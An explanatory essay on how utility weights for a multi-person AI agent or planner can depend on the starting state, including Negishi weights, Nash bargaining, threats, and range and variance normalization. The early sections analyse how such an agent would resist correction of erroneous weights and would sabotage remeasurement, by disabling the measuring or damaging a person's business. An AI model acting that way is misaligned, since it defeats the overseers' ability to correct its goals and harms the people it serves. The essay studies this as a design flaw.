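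A simple check is whether A would still propose land as the measure if B owned most of it. If not, A probably proposed it because A owns the land. The check is less useful when one person designs the rule alone. Peitler acknowledges that tossing a coin would stop a biased arbitrator from giving an item to a favourite, but sets the point aside because his theory describes what an unbiased arbitrator should do. That assumption matters a great deal when the weights depend on the initial state, because a biased arbitrator can favour someone by choosing what to measure and then apply the weights impartially.

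### Measuring the state again

If the first measurement produces bad weights, an agent that foresees a second measurement to correct them has a reason to prevent it.

Suppose the agent started with equal shares, so its utility function is (5, 6, 5) and it plans to choose y. A's business then does well, and a second measurement would put the shares at 0.7 and 0.3. After that measurement the agent would choose x, which its present utility function values at 5, compared with 6 for y. It would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of utility to avoid the second measurement. It could disable whatever measures the shares, or damage A's business so that the shares stay near one half. It would damage B's business for the same reason if B were getting richer.

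The more unequal the agent's present weights are, the more it may lose if they change. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it values x at 7 and z at 3. If it expects a new measurement to reverse the weights, it would give up as much as 4 units to prevent the measurement, because it judges its future behaviour by its present values. Armstrong's naive agent avoided asking whether cake or death was correct for the same reason.

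Someone who controls the shares could exploit an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent has arranged for y, and each change of plan takes half a point from both A and B. The agent replaces y with x after a measurement of 0.7, x with z after a measurement of 0.3, and z with y after a measurement of 0.5. Each change is an improvement by the weights at the time, even counting the half-point loss, but the agent ends up back at y with A and B each 1.5 points worse off.

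Repeated measurement can also turn a small lead into a permanent one. Suppose A starts with a share of 0.61, so the agent chooses x, and x leaves A with all the resources, as it did with outcome-dependent weights. At the next measurement A's weight is 1, so B's interests no longer count. The first agent has no reason to object, because its successor will also choose x. But it values x at 6.1 and y at 6, so it would give up a little to stop the shares returning to 0.5, since its successor would then choose y.

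### Weights that nobody can correct

If nobody measures the state again, the agent's goals stay the same, but so do any mistakes in the weights. Suppose A and B had equal shares at the start, but a clerk recorded 0.7 for A. The agent's utility function is then (7, 6, 3). If someone discovers the error and offers to correct the weights, the agent expects this to replace x with y, which it values 1 unit less, so it would give up as much as 1 unit to prevent the correction.

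The designers can avoid this particular problem by defining the weights as the true shares at the start instead of the recorded ones. The agent is then uncertain about a fact it can't change, and it would welcome new evidence about that fact, such as proof of the clerk's error, because the evidence can improve its decisions. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable.

This doesn't help if the measurement was accurate but the initial distribution was unjust. Suppose A really did have 0.7 of the resources because A had stolen from B the day before. Learning of the theft wouldn't change the weights, because they depend only on what each person had, not on what each should have had. By contrast, an agent whose weights were its credences in moral theories could revise them in response to an argument about theft.

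Weights based on the initial state also leave out people born later, unless someone with weight cares about them. Letting people share their weight with the next generation may not solve this. Suppose nine tenths of each generation pass on all their weight, while the rest keep theirs permanently. The people who keep it hold 10 per cent of the total after one generation and 19 per cent after two. After n generations they hold a fraction 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the total, which is more than half once n reaches 7.

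Initial-state weights are locked in, as fixed weights are, but they also turn a temporary fact into a permanent priority. A theft on the day before the measurement could give A an advantage for as long as the agent operates, whereas it would not have affected equal fixed weights.

### In defence of the starting point

Within a single run, initial-state weights are as safe as fixed weights. If A and B start with equal shares, the agent has nothing to gain by moving resources to A, because the weights stay equal. By contrast, an agent whose weights depend on final shares could choose an option that is worse for both A and B, even if it knew the initial state with certainty. Initial-state weights are dangerous mainly because of what people do before the shares are measured, and because of what the agent does if it expects another measurement.

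If the relevant state is far enough in the past, people can't manipulate it either. For example, nobody can now change how much land A's grandparents owned. The argument about expectations also doesn't apply directly, because there is no longer a time when both initial states are possible.

The weights should probably depend on some facts about the initial state, such as a list of whose utility functions to include. Leaving that list open would be risky, because an agent that gave equal weight to everyone who came to exist could raise its score by creating many people who are easy to satisfy. A commenter on *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* similarly says we would want a friendly AI to add up the considered wishes of the people who exist now, rather than the utility functions of whatever agents happen to exist. The commenter admits that there is some debate about whom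 to include. Another reader doubts that this proposal, known as coherent extrapolated volition, involves a separate utility function for each person.

A person may also have earned a larger weight. If A pays 70 per cent of the price of a shared lottery ticket, it isn't obviously unfair for A to have more influence over the choice of ticket. With equal weights, A might not contribute, and both people could end up worse off. But this argument supports weights based on contributions to the shared project, so A's other property is relevant only if it affects the terms A would accept.

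*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* uses an example from the economist Pearce to argue that a planner needs to know more than how people rank the available options. Four of five children in a kindergarten prefer option x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to option y, which gives each of them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. We can tell that the four only slightly prefer x because we can compare missing out on one toy with much worse things that could happen to them, even though those things are not among the options.

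Such facts can affect the decision without changing anyone's weight. If the fifth child gets far more utility from y than from x, while the others get nearly the same utility from both, then y has the higher sum under fixed equal weights. If B is starving at the start, u_B should assign more value to food. A sum with fixed weights can therefore reflect need, provided that the utility functions share a common scale. Weights based on initial wealth would instead give less weight to a starving person, who usually has a small share of the resources.

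### Choosing the date

The simplest way to keep A and B from competing over the initial state is to measure it at an early date, preferably one that has already passed. Neither can then increase its weight by acquiring more resources tomorrow.

Taking the weights from an earlier date works only if people didn't expect it. If governments regularly set up agents with weights from ten years earlier, people will compete now over the weights that will be used in ten years. An older date also makes the measurement a worse guide to anyone's present claims.

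People can also choose the date to suit themselves. If A's share was 0.3 twenty years ago, 0.5 ten years ago and 0.7 last year, whoever picks the date can select z, y or x. Averaging over many years would reduce this problem, because a brief change would affect the result less. Across these three dates, A's average share is 0.5. But somebody still has to decide which years to include and which resources to count.

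CLR suggests correcting the data instead. In practice, it proposes first weighting value systems by how many people interested in the compromise hold them and how influential those people are. It would then flatten the distribution, using an estimate of how common each value system would have been without founder effects, the lasting influence of whoever happened to come first. The estimate could draw on surveys of people's moral intuitions. If A has a weight of 0.7 and we think it would have been 0.5 without founder effects, moving halfway gives A 0.6, which makes the agent indifferent between x and y. The correction reduces the influence of luck and perhaps of theft, but A and B can still disagree about how large it should be.

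### A veil of ignorance

Another remedy is to choose the weights as if we didn't know who would benefit from them. Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, and John Rawls later made a similar idea famous as the veil of ignorance. If you are equally likely to be A or B, you would weight their utilities equally, which gives an expected utility of 5 from x, 5 from z and 6 from y. Knowing that A owns 70 per cent of the resources wouldn't change the weights, because you could just as easily be B.

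A weaker veil hides only the starting shares, so A knows who she is but not how rich she will be. If both starts are equally likely, she still prefers fixed equal weights, which give her 6 instead of the 5 she expects under the initial-state rule. But if she has an 80 per cent chance of starting with a 0.7 share, she expects 8 under that rule and would refuse equal weights. The weaker veil therefore leads everyone to accept equal weights only when their prospects are similar.

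Philosophers disagree about what people would choose even behind the full veil. Rawls thought they would accept the difference principle, which favours the worst off. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, denies this. In the main example, the difference principle and maximizing expected utility both favour y. But suppose another outcome were worth 14 to A and 2 to B. Someone with an equal chance of being A or B would expect 8 from it and prefer it to y, while the difference principle would still select y because y gives the worse-off person 6 instead of 2.

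A veil of ignorance doesn't always rule out weights that depend on the situation. In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato (2007) considers people who will face a random series of bargaining problems and can only use rules that ignore the units of their utility functions. For a certain class of probability distributions, each person gets the highest expected utility from the rule that rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 in each problem and picks the outcome with the largest sum.

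The effective weights under this rule change from one problem to the next. This doesn't contradict the argument for fixed weights, which assumed that the utilities of A and B are on a common scale that stays the same for every initial state.

### Ignoring the start on purpose

A veil is a thought experiment, but the people who set up the agent usually know their positions. They could still act as if they had made an agreement before knowing them. CLR calls this an updateless compromise and explains it with two brothers who share a pizza. One is hungrier and likes pizza more, but before dinner either of them might have been the hungrier one, so they would have agreed at that point that the hungrier brother should get more.

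Suppose there are eight slices, and each is worth 2 points to the hungrier brother and 1 to the other. If they always take four each, each expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6 points. If the hungrier one takes six, each expects ½ × 12 + ½ × 2 = 7. An updateless brother who turns out to be less hungry accepts two slices, although he would now prefer four.

The brothers take hunger into account, since it changes how much each slice is worth, but they don't let anyone use his position to demand a better rule. Likewise, an updateless agent for A and B would ignore a starting share of 0.7 when setting the weights, and would choose y. It would also ignore any second measurement it expected, so it would have no reason to interfere with A's business.

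CLR is sceptical that people can do this, especially once they learn they are on the losing side. It also doubts that there is a true original position to return to, because most people have at least a rough idea of whether an agreement would favour them. If I commit to one because I suspect it will favour me, I can't assume that people without that suspicion will commit too. CLR does accept that it may be reasonable to commit now to honouring any commitment that, on reflection, it would have been rational to make earlier.

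How far back the imagined agreement goes also affects the weights. If A and B go back to a time when they had equal prospects, they can agree on equal weights. If they only go back to when A already had an 80 per cent chance of starting with 0.7, A will insist on an expected utility of at least 8. The lottery between x and y that gives A 8.2 and B 2.7 would satisfy both, but it maximizes a weighted sum only if A's weight is 0.6, so the fixed weights then reflect A's better prospects.

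## How weights come to depend on the starting point: wealth, bargaining position and feasible range

Weights can depend on the starting point even if nobody deliberately bases them on initial holdings such as land or livestock. A competitive market distributes goods as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of utilities in which the rich have larger weights. The best-known bargaining rule gives more weight to whoever gains less from an agreement. A common method of putting utilities on one scale sets each person's weight by the best and worst outcomes available.

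### Markets and wealth

In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys what they like best and prices balance supply with demand. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a planner could reach the same result by maximizing a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, using only the available resources (Maliar and Maliar, 2005, *An Analytical Construction of Constantinides' Social Utility Function*).

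To find the weights, write μᵢ for person i's marginal utility of income, the utility she gets from one more unit of money. She keeps buying a good until the utility of the last unit equals μᵢp, where p is the price. If the planner gives her a weight of 1/μᵢ, the weighted utility of that last unit is

(1/μᵢ) × μᵢp = p

Everyone faces the same price, so the planner can't raise the weighted sum of utilities by moving a unit from one person to another. As long as everyone has diminishing returns, no other distribution gives a higher sum.

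An extra unit of money usually matters less to a rich person, so μᵢ is smaller and the weight is larger. Suppose A has an income of 40 and B has an income of 1, and the utility of each is the logarithm of income. Their marginal utilities are 1/40 and 1, so their weights are 40 and 1. The table shows how the planner values a very small transfer from A to B, per unit of money:

| | B's gain | A's loss | Net gain |
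|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Negishi weights | 1 × 1 = 1 | 40 × 0.025 = 1 | 0 |

The transfer is clearly an improvement under equal weights, but under Negishi weights it leaves the weighted total unchanged, and a larger transfer lowers it. Moving one unit from A to B would raise B's utility by 0.69 and lower A's by 0.025, but the planner would count A's loss as 1.01.

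With logarithmic utility, these weights of 40 and 1, divided by their total, equal each person's share of all income. With square-root utility, the weights would still favour A, but only by √40 to 1, or about 6.3 to 1. If B had started with 40 and A with 1, the planner would have preserved that distribution too.

The market outcome is not necessarily fair. Maliar and Maliar contrast Negishi's planner with the planner of traditional welfare economics, who owns everything and chooses the best distribution. Negishi's planner has to reproduce the distribution that already exists, so the weights need not be socially optimal.

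We can also use the weights to find an equilibrium. We start by guessing that they are equal, which gives A and B 20.5 units each. B's share then costs 19.5 more than B's income, while A has 19.5 left over, so we raise A's weight and try again. The process stops at 40 to 1, when each person's share costs exactly their income.

For any one set of weights, the whole economy acts like a single consumer with a utility function over total quantities of goods. But this function can change with the distribution of wealth. Suppose everyone's utility is √f + t^(3/4), where f is food and t is travel, so returns diminish faster for food. Using a formula from Maliar and Maliar, we can calculate the combined function for total food F and total travel T:

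| Weights on A and B | Combined utility function |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71√F + 0.59T^(3/4) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.91√F + 0.90T^(3/4) |

The combined preferences put more weight on travel relative to food in the second economy, although A and B have the same tastes in both. If the returns to food and travel diminished at the same rate, the two coefficients would always be equal, and the distribution of wealth wouldn't affect the combined preferences.

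### Negishi weights in climate models

In the 1990s William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used Negishi weights in RICE, a model that divides the world into regions and computes the best path of greenhouse gas emissions. With equal weights, the best solution in such a model would include moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal, which would overshadow its results on emissions. Negishi weights remove these transfers from the solution.

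Elizabeth Stanton objected in 2011 that the weights keep the existing distribution of income between regions fixed, and that most users of the models don't know about this assumption. The weights also affect policies that have nothing to do with transfers. In the example with incomes of 40 and 1, a policy that raises A's income by two cents and lowers B's by one cent passes the test, although with equal weights B's loss would count 20 times as much as A's gain.

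Modellers reply that they are working out which emissions would be efficient if governments won't make enormous transfers, and that this doesn't commit them to calling the distribution just. Money would also probably help poor countries more than a change in the price of carbon. That is a good reason not to use climate policy as the main tool for redistribution, but it doesn't require Negishi weights. A model can give everyone equal weight and rule out transfers, as some newer models do, and still count a flood as worse when the victims are poor.

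In 2023 the United States issued guidance that let agencies give a dollar more weight in cost-benefit analysis if it went to a poorer person. It withdrew the guidance in 2025.

### The Nash product

People who bargain don't need a planner, but the agreement they reach may still maximize a weighted sum. Let dᵢ be person i's fallback, the utility that i gets if there is no agreement. In 1950 John Nash proposed that, among the options that leave nobody below their fallback, the parties should choose the one that maximizes

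(U_A − d_A)(U_B − d_B)

This is the same choice as the geometric mean of expected utilities would make if each fallback were the zero point.

Now consider a small move along the Pareto frontier that changes the two utilities by ΔA and ΔB. At the best point, any proportional increase in one person's gain from the agreement exactly offsets the proportional decrease in the other's:

ΔA/(U_A − d_A) + ΔB/(U_B − d_B) = 0

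A planner who maximized a weighted sum with weights of 1/(Uᵢ − dᵢ) would choose the same point. So the less a person gains from the agreement, the larger that person's implied weight. We can't work out the weights in advance, because they depend on the agreement. Like the geometric mean, the rule needs no common unit, because multiplying A's utilities by ten divides A's implied weight by ten.

Suppose A and B can reach any point on the quarter-circle a² + b² = 100, where a is A's utility and b is B's. At any point on the curve, the tangent line gives weights in the ratio a to b. If A's fallback utility is 4 and B's is 0, the implied weights are in the ratio 1/(a − 4) to 1/b, so b² = a(a − 4). Substituting this into a² + b² = 100 gives a = 1 + √51, or about 8.14.

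| Fallbacks for A and B | Agreement | Implied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 7.07, 7.07 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4, 0 | 8.14, 5.81 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| 8, 0 | 9.35, 3.55 | 0.72, 0.28 |

The frontier is the same in each row. Having the fallback moves the agreement in A's favour, even though A never has to use it.

In the main example with outcomes x, y and z, fallbacks of 4 for A and 0 for B lead to a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of x and a 75 per cent chance of y, worth 7 to A and 4.5 to B. The implied weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Under these weights x, y and the lottery have the same weighted average, so the weights alone don't determine that the lottery is chosen.

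*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* reviews the two main arguments for Nash's rule. The first derives the rule from axioms: the agreement should be Pareto-optimal, it shouldn't depend on the zero points or units of the utility functions, it should treat the parties alike, and it shouldn't change if we remove options they wouldn't have chosen. The second is based on how people would bargain. If two people take turns making offers, and each refusal brings a small risk that the talks collapse, the agreement they reach approaches Nash's as that risk shrinks towards zero.

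### Threats

If the agreement depends on the fallbacks, A can benefit by lowering B's fallback as well as by raising A's own. Nash added this possibility in 1953. Before bargaining, each player chooses what to do if the talks fail, knowing that the agreement will maximize the Nash product with the resulting fallbacks. In equilibrium, neither player can get a better agreement by changing that choice.

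*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which one player, whom we can call A, has two actions and the other, B, has three. A's utility comes first in each cell:

| | B takes action 1 | B takes action 2 | B takes action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes action 1 | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| A takes action 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without an agreement, each player does best with action 2 whatever the other does, so both get 3. If we use this outcome as the fallback, the Nash product is highest in the top left cell, where both get 4.

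But B can threaten to take action 3 if the talks fail. Compared with 3 each, B would lose only 1 point, while A would lose 6. The fallbacks are then −3 for A and 2 for B, and the Nash product is largest for a lottery over the first two cells in the top row, which is worth 2.5 to A and 4.75 to B. B's implied weight rises from one half to two thirds. Although B never has to carry out the threat, A does worse than if the two had never tried to cooperate.

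The threat works only if B can commit to an action that B would regret taking. According to the same work, rational agents should probably refuse to give in to coercion. If so, a threat shouldn't count as the fallback. But to apply this advice, A and B have to agree on what B would have done anyway, because that separates a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade. When weights depend on fallbacks that people can change, people can shift the weights in their own favor, and the easiest way may be to make things worse for someone else.

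### How much a fallback justifies

The usual argument for taking fallbacks into account is that nobody will join an agreement that leaves them worse off. On the quarter-circle, equal weights give A 7.07. If A can get 8 alone, A will refuse, and B will be left with 0. Maximising the Nash product avoids this by giving A 9.35 and B 3.55.

However, A would also accept much less than 9.35. The smallest weight that keeps A in the agreement is 4/7, which gives A 8 and B 6. If A's fallback is only 4, A gains from joining even with equal weights, so the weights don't need adjusting. The Nash product still moves the agreement from (7.07, 7.07) to (8.14, 5.81), which can't be justified by the need to secure A's participation. A defender of this shift has to argue that A would successfully hold out for more, or that Nash's axioms are fair.

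Using what each player would get alone as the fallback may also fail to keep everyone in the agreement, because some players could do better by leaving together. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes three players who would each get 3 alone. Under Nash's rule, the first two get 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67, but the first two could leave together and get 5 each. The third player gains the most despite being able to do little for the others, because the rule takes into account only what each player could get alone, not what each contributes.

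### The feasible range

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different bargaining rule in 1975. It measures each person's gain as a fraction of the most they could have gained, and selects the point on the frontier where these fractions are equal. On the quarter-circle with fallbacks of 4 and 0, A could gain at most 6 and B at most 10, so the rule gives about (7.77, 6.29). Under this rule, the weights depend on each person's best feasible outcome as well as on the fallbacks.

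We can also set the weights without using fallbacks. Range normalization rescales each person's utility function so that their worst feasible outcome has utility 0 and their best has utility 1. Each person's weight is then 1 divided by the difference between their best and worst utilities before rescaling. Adding up the rescaled functions gives the rule known as relative utilitarianism.

In the main example, both utility functions run from 0 to 10, so A and B start with equal weights. Suppose z then becomes unattainable:

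| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with all three outcomes | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, with all three outcomes | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| A, without z | 1 | 0 | – |
| B, without z | 0 | 1 | – |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | – |

Once z is impossible, A's range shrinks to 4 and B's to 6, so their weights are in the ratio 1/4 to 1/6, or 0.6 to 0.4. The agent preferred y to x while z was possible, but is now indifferent between them, although nobody's feelings about x or y have changed. With only two options, everyone who has a preference gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the rule reduces to a majority vote, however strongly the minority feels.

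New options can change the weights too. Suppose z is still available and A makes possible a fourth outcome worth 5 to A and −10 to B. B's range doubles, so B's weight halves. The sums are now 1.5 for x, 1.4 for y, 1 for z and 0.5 for the new outcome, and the agent chooses x. A has gained by making possible an outcome that is terrible for B and that neither of them would choose. This resembles B's threat in the bargaining example, except that A doesn't have to commit to anything.

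To prevent this, we could measure each person's range over a fixed list of conceivable outcomes, attainable or not. Losing z would then not change the weights. But the weights would depend on what we put on the list, because including an outcome that is extremely bad for B would lower B's weight.

### Axioms for equal ranges

Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives a better reason than convenience for range normalization by deriving it from axioms about how a society's ranking should respond to its members' preferences. The Pareto condition implies a weighted sum, but it allows the weights to depend on everyone's preferences in any way. Three further conditions restrict the weights.

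- Extended Pareto applies the Pareto condition to groups. However we divide society into two groups, there must be some way of combining the preferences within each group so that society weakly prefers an option whenever both groups do. This makes each person's weight depend only on that person's own preferences.
- Anonymity requires that swapping people's preferences leave society's ranking unchanged, so the same formula determines every weight.
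- A weak form of independence says, roughly, that redundant outcomes can't affect the ranking of the others. An outcome is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the rest.

Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies these conditions when there are at least four outcomes, at least three people and enough variety in their preferences. In the main example, an outcome worth 5 to both A and B would be redundant, because both would like it as much as a coin toss between x and z. But z is not redundant, because no lottery over x and y is as good for B. The axioms therefore allow the weights to change when z disappears.

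Dhillon observes that the independence condition makes the problem look much like bargaining, except that the fallback has no special role. People therefore gain nothing from ordinary threats, but those with good fallbacks may refuse to take part.

Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, reports that Dhillon and Mertens reached the same rule in 1999 by weakening the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow required society's ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. Brandl explains why this is too strict with an example in which one person values three options at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. If α is close to 0, the third option seems the worst for society, and if α is close to 1, it seems the best. Arrow's condition would require the same ranking in both cases, because neither person's order has changed.

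Brandl also extends the rule to people with different beliefs. Society averages the beliefs of everyone who prefers some option to another, and adds up their utility functions, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gilboa and colleagues had already derived linear averages of beliefs and utilities, but their condition let each person's weights depend on everyone else's preferences.

To rule that out, Brandl considers a society that is indifferent between two options and has a member who is indifferent about everything. Suppose this member comes to prefer the first option. Society should then prefer it too, provided that the member's new beliefs and society's old beliefs assign the same probability to each option leading to each outcome. This condition excludes agreements that rest on conflicting forecasts, like the one between the two gentlemen who both want a duel.

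### Variance and exaggeration

Another way to set the scale is variance normalization, which divides each utility function by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely a person's utilities vary across all the outcomes. Compared with range normalization, it gives more weight to people who care strongly about only a few outcomes. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes. A values one of them at 1 and the rest at 0, while B values half of them at 1 and half at 0. Range normalization gives A and B equal weights. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so variance normalization gives A five times B's weight. Some people find this fairer because A will almost never face a choice that affects the one outcome A cares about.

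MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt support variance normalization for a similar reason. Under strong assumptions about what people don't know, it gives everyone the same chance of changing the decision. But the standard deviation depends on how probable each outcome is, so people who disagree about the probabilities will also disagree about the weights.

Both methods can reward exaggeration. Suppose A values three outcomes at 10, 6 and 0, and B values them at 4, 10 and 0. With range normalization, the first outcome scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the second scores 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so the second wins. If A claims the second outcome is worth 0, its score falls to 1 and the first outcome wins, so A gets 10 instead of 6. B can respond by claiming the first outcome is worth 0, which produces a tie.

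Under variance normalization, A's false report lowers A's weight by about 13 per cent, because its standard deviation is 4.71, compared with 4.11 for the true report. The first outcome is still chosen. A also knew what B would report, whereas the argument for equal influence assumes that people don't know this about each other.

Checking that people tell the truth wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the rules also reward people whose preferences really are extreme. A movement that taught its members to see every compromise as worthless would gain the same advantage as A without anyone lying. Everyone else would be better off if its members still saw some value in second-best outcomes.

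### Different rules, different units

Caradonna and Raines (2026) show in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* that several of these seemingly unrelated rules add up utilities measured in a common unit. They define a unit by a change that we could make to any outcome. If an extra dollar adds 1 to each person's utility however much they already have, a dollar is a common unit. If multiplying everyone's resources by the same factor always adds the same amount to each person's utility, as it does when utility is logarithmic, we can use that proportional increase instead.

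For people who maximize expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash product are all sums of this kind. The Nash product qualifies because maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of its factors. When preferences are varied enough, these three rules and some simple combinations of them are the only ones that add up comparable utilities.

This answers the complaint that adding utilities is meaningless without a common scale, but it doesn't determine which scale to use. Caradonna and Raines accept that when several units are possible, we need economic or ethical reasons to choose between them. Someone who benefits from a good fallback therefore can't defend the Nash product by pointing out that its units are comparable, since those of relative utilitarianism are comparable too.

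### Agents that never meet

Choosing weights is especially difficult for agents that can't negotiate. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) considers agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect one another. If they reason in similar ways, one agent's decision to help the others is evidence that the others are helping too. Each can then gain by giving some weight to everyone's values, and Oesterheld argues that they should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum.

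The quarter-circle shows why the weights should be the same. Suppose each of two agents can produce any point on it in its own region, and the utilities from both regions add up:

| What the agents maximize | First agent produces | Second agent produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own utility | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 10 |
| A sum weighted 4 to 3 in their own favour | 8, 6 | 6, 8 | 14, 14 |
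| The same equally weighted sum | 7.07, 7.07 | 7.07, 7.07 | 14.14, 14.14 |

Even a mild bias leaves both agents worse off than they could be. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* proves that this always happens when the agents' frontiers are smooth and their weights differ.

That leaves open which weights the agents should share. Oesterheld argues against range normalization because it can leave some agents worse off than no compromise at all. For example, a millionaire who gave a beggar's aims equal weight would spend half her fortune on them and get little in return. Oesterheld suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise, and considers variance normalization promising.

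But expected gains depend on what the agents know when they choose. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will share control of a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake, but they don't yet know which. The first likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the second has the opposite tastes. Each can have the machine send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other agent.

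Suppose the cake turns out to be vanilla, which is worth 1 per cake to the first agent and 2 to the second. If the agents had agreed on equal weights beforehand, the second agent gets all 2.2 cakes. If they choose the weights only after learning the flavor, they may double the first agent's weight to even things out, and each then sends cake to the other.

| When they choose the weights | First agent's utility | Second agent's utility | Average |
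|---|---|---|---|
| Before they know the flavour | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| After they know the flavour | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No compromise | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

If the two flavours are equally likely, the last column also shows what each agent can expect in advance. Both would do better if they fixed the weights before learning the flavour, just as A and B did better with weights that ignored their starting shares, so Oesterheld recommends committing to the weights early. But once the first agent knows the flavour is vanilla, it would do better with no compromise at all.

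*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* therefore requires that everyone expect to gain, and rejects variance normalization because it doesn't guarantee this. In its example, one player gets 0 without a compromise, and the normalized sum selects an outcome worth −1 to that player and 3 to the other. This is weaker evidence against variance normalization than it looks, because no outcome is worth more than 0 to the first player. No rule could have offered that player a gain, so the two players may have nothing to trade.

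The same work favours the Nash product. Agents that can't communicate need a rule that each can find independently, and a rule that follows from a few simple axioms is a natural candidate. But the Nash product depends on each agent's fallback, which is what it gets without an agreement, and it isn't clear what that is when nobody bargains. The obvious choice is what each agent would get if every agent pursued only its own values. However, a third agent sometimes benefits from two others' separate efforts and is harmed when those two cooperate. The two can then do better by working together than by joining any agreement that gives everyone at least their fallback.
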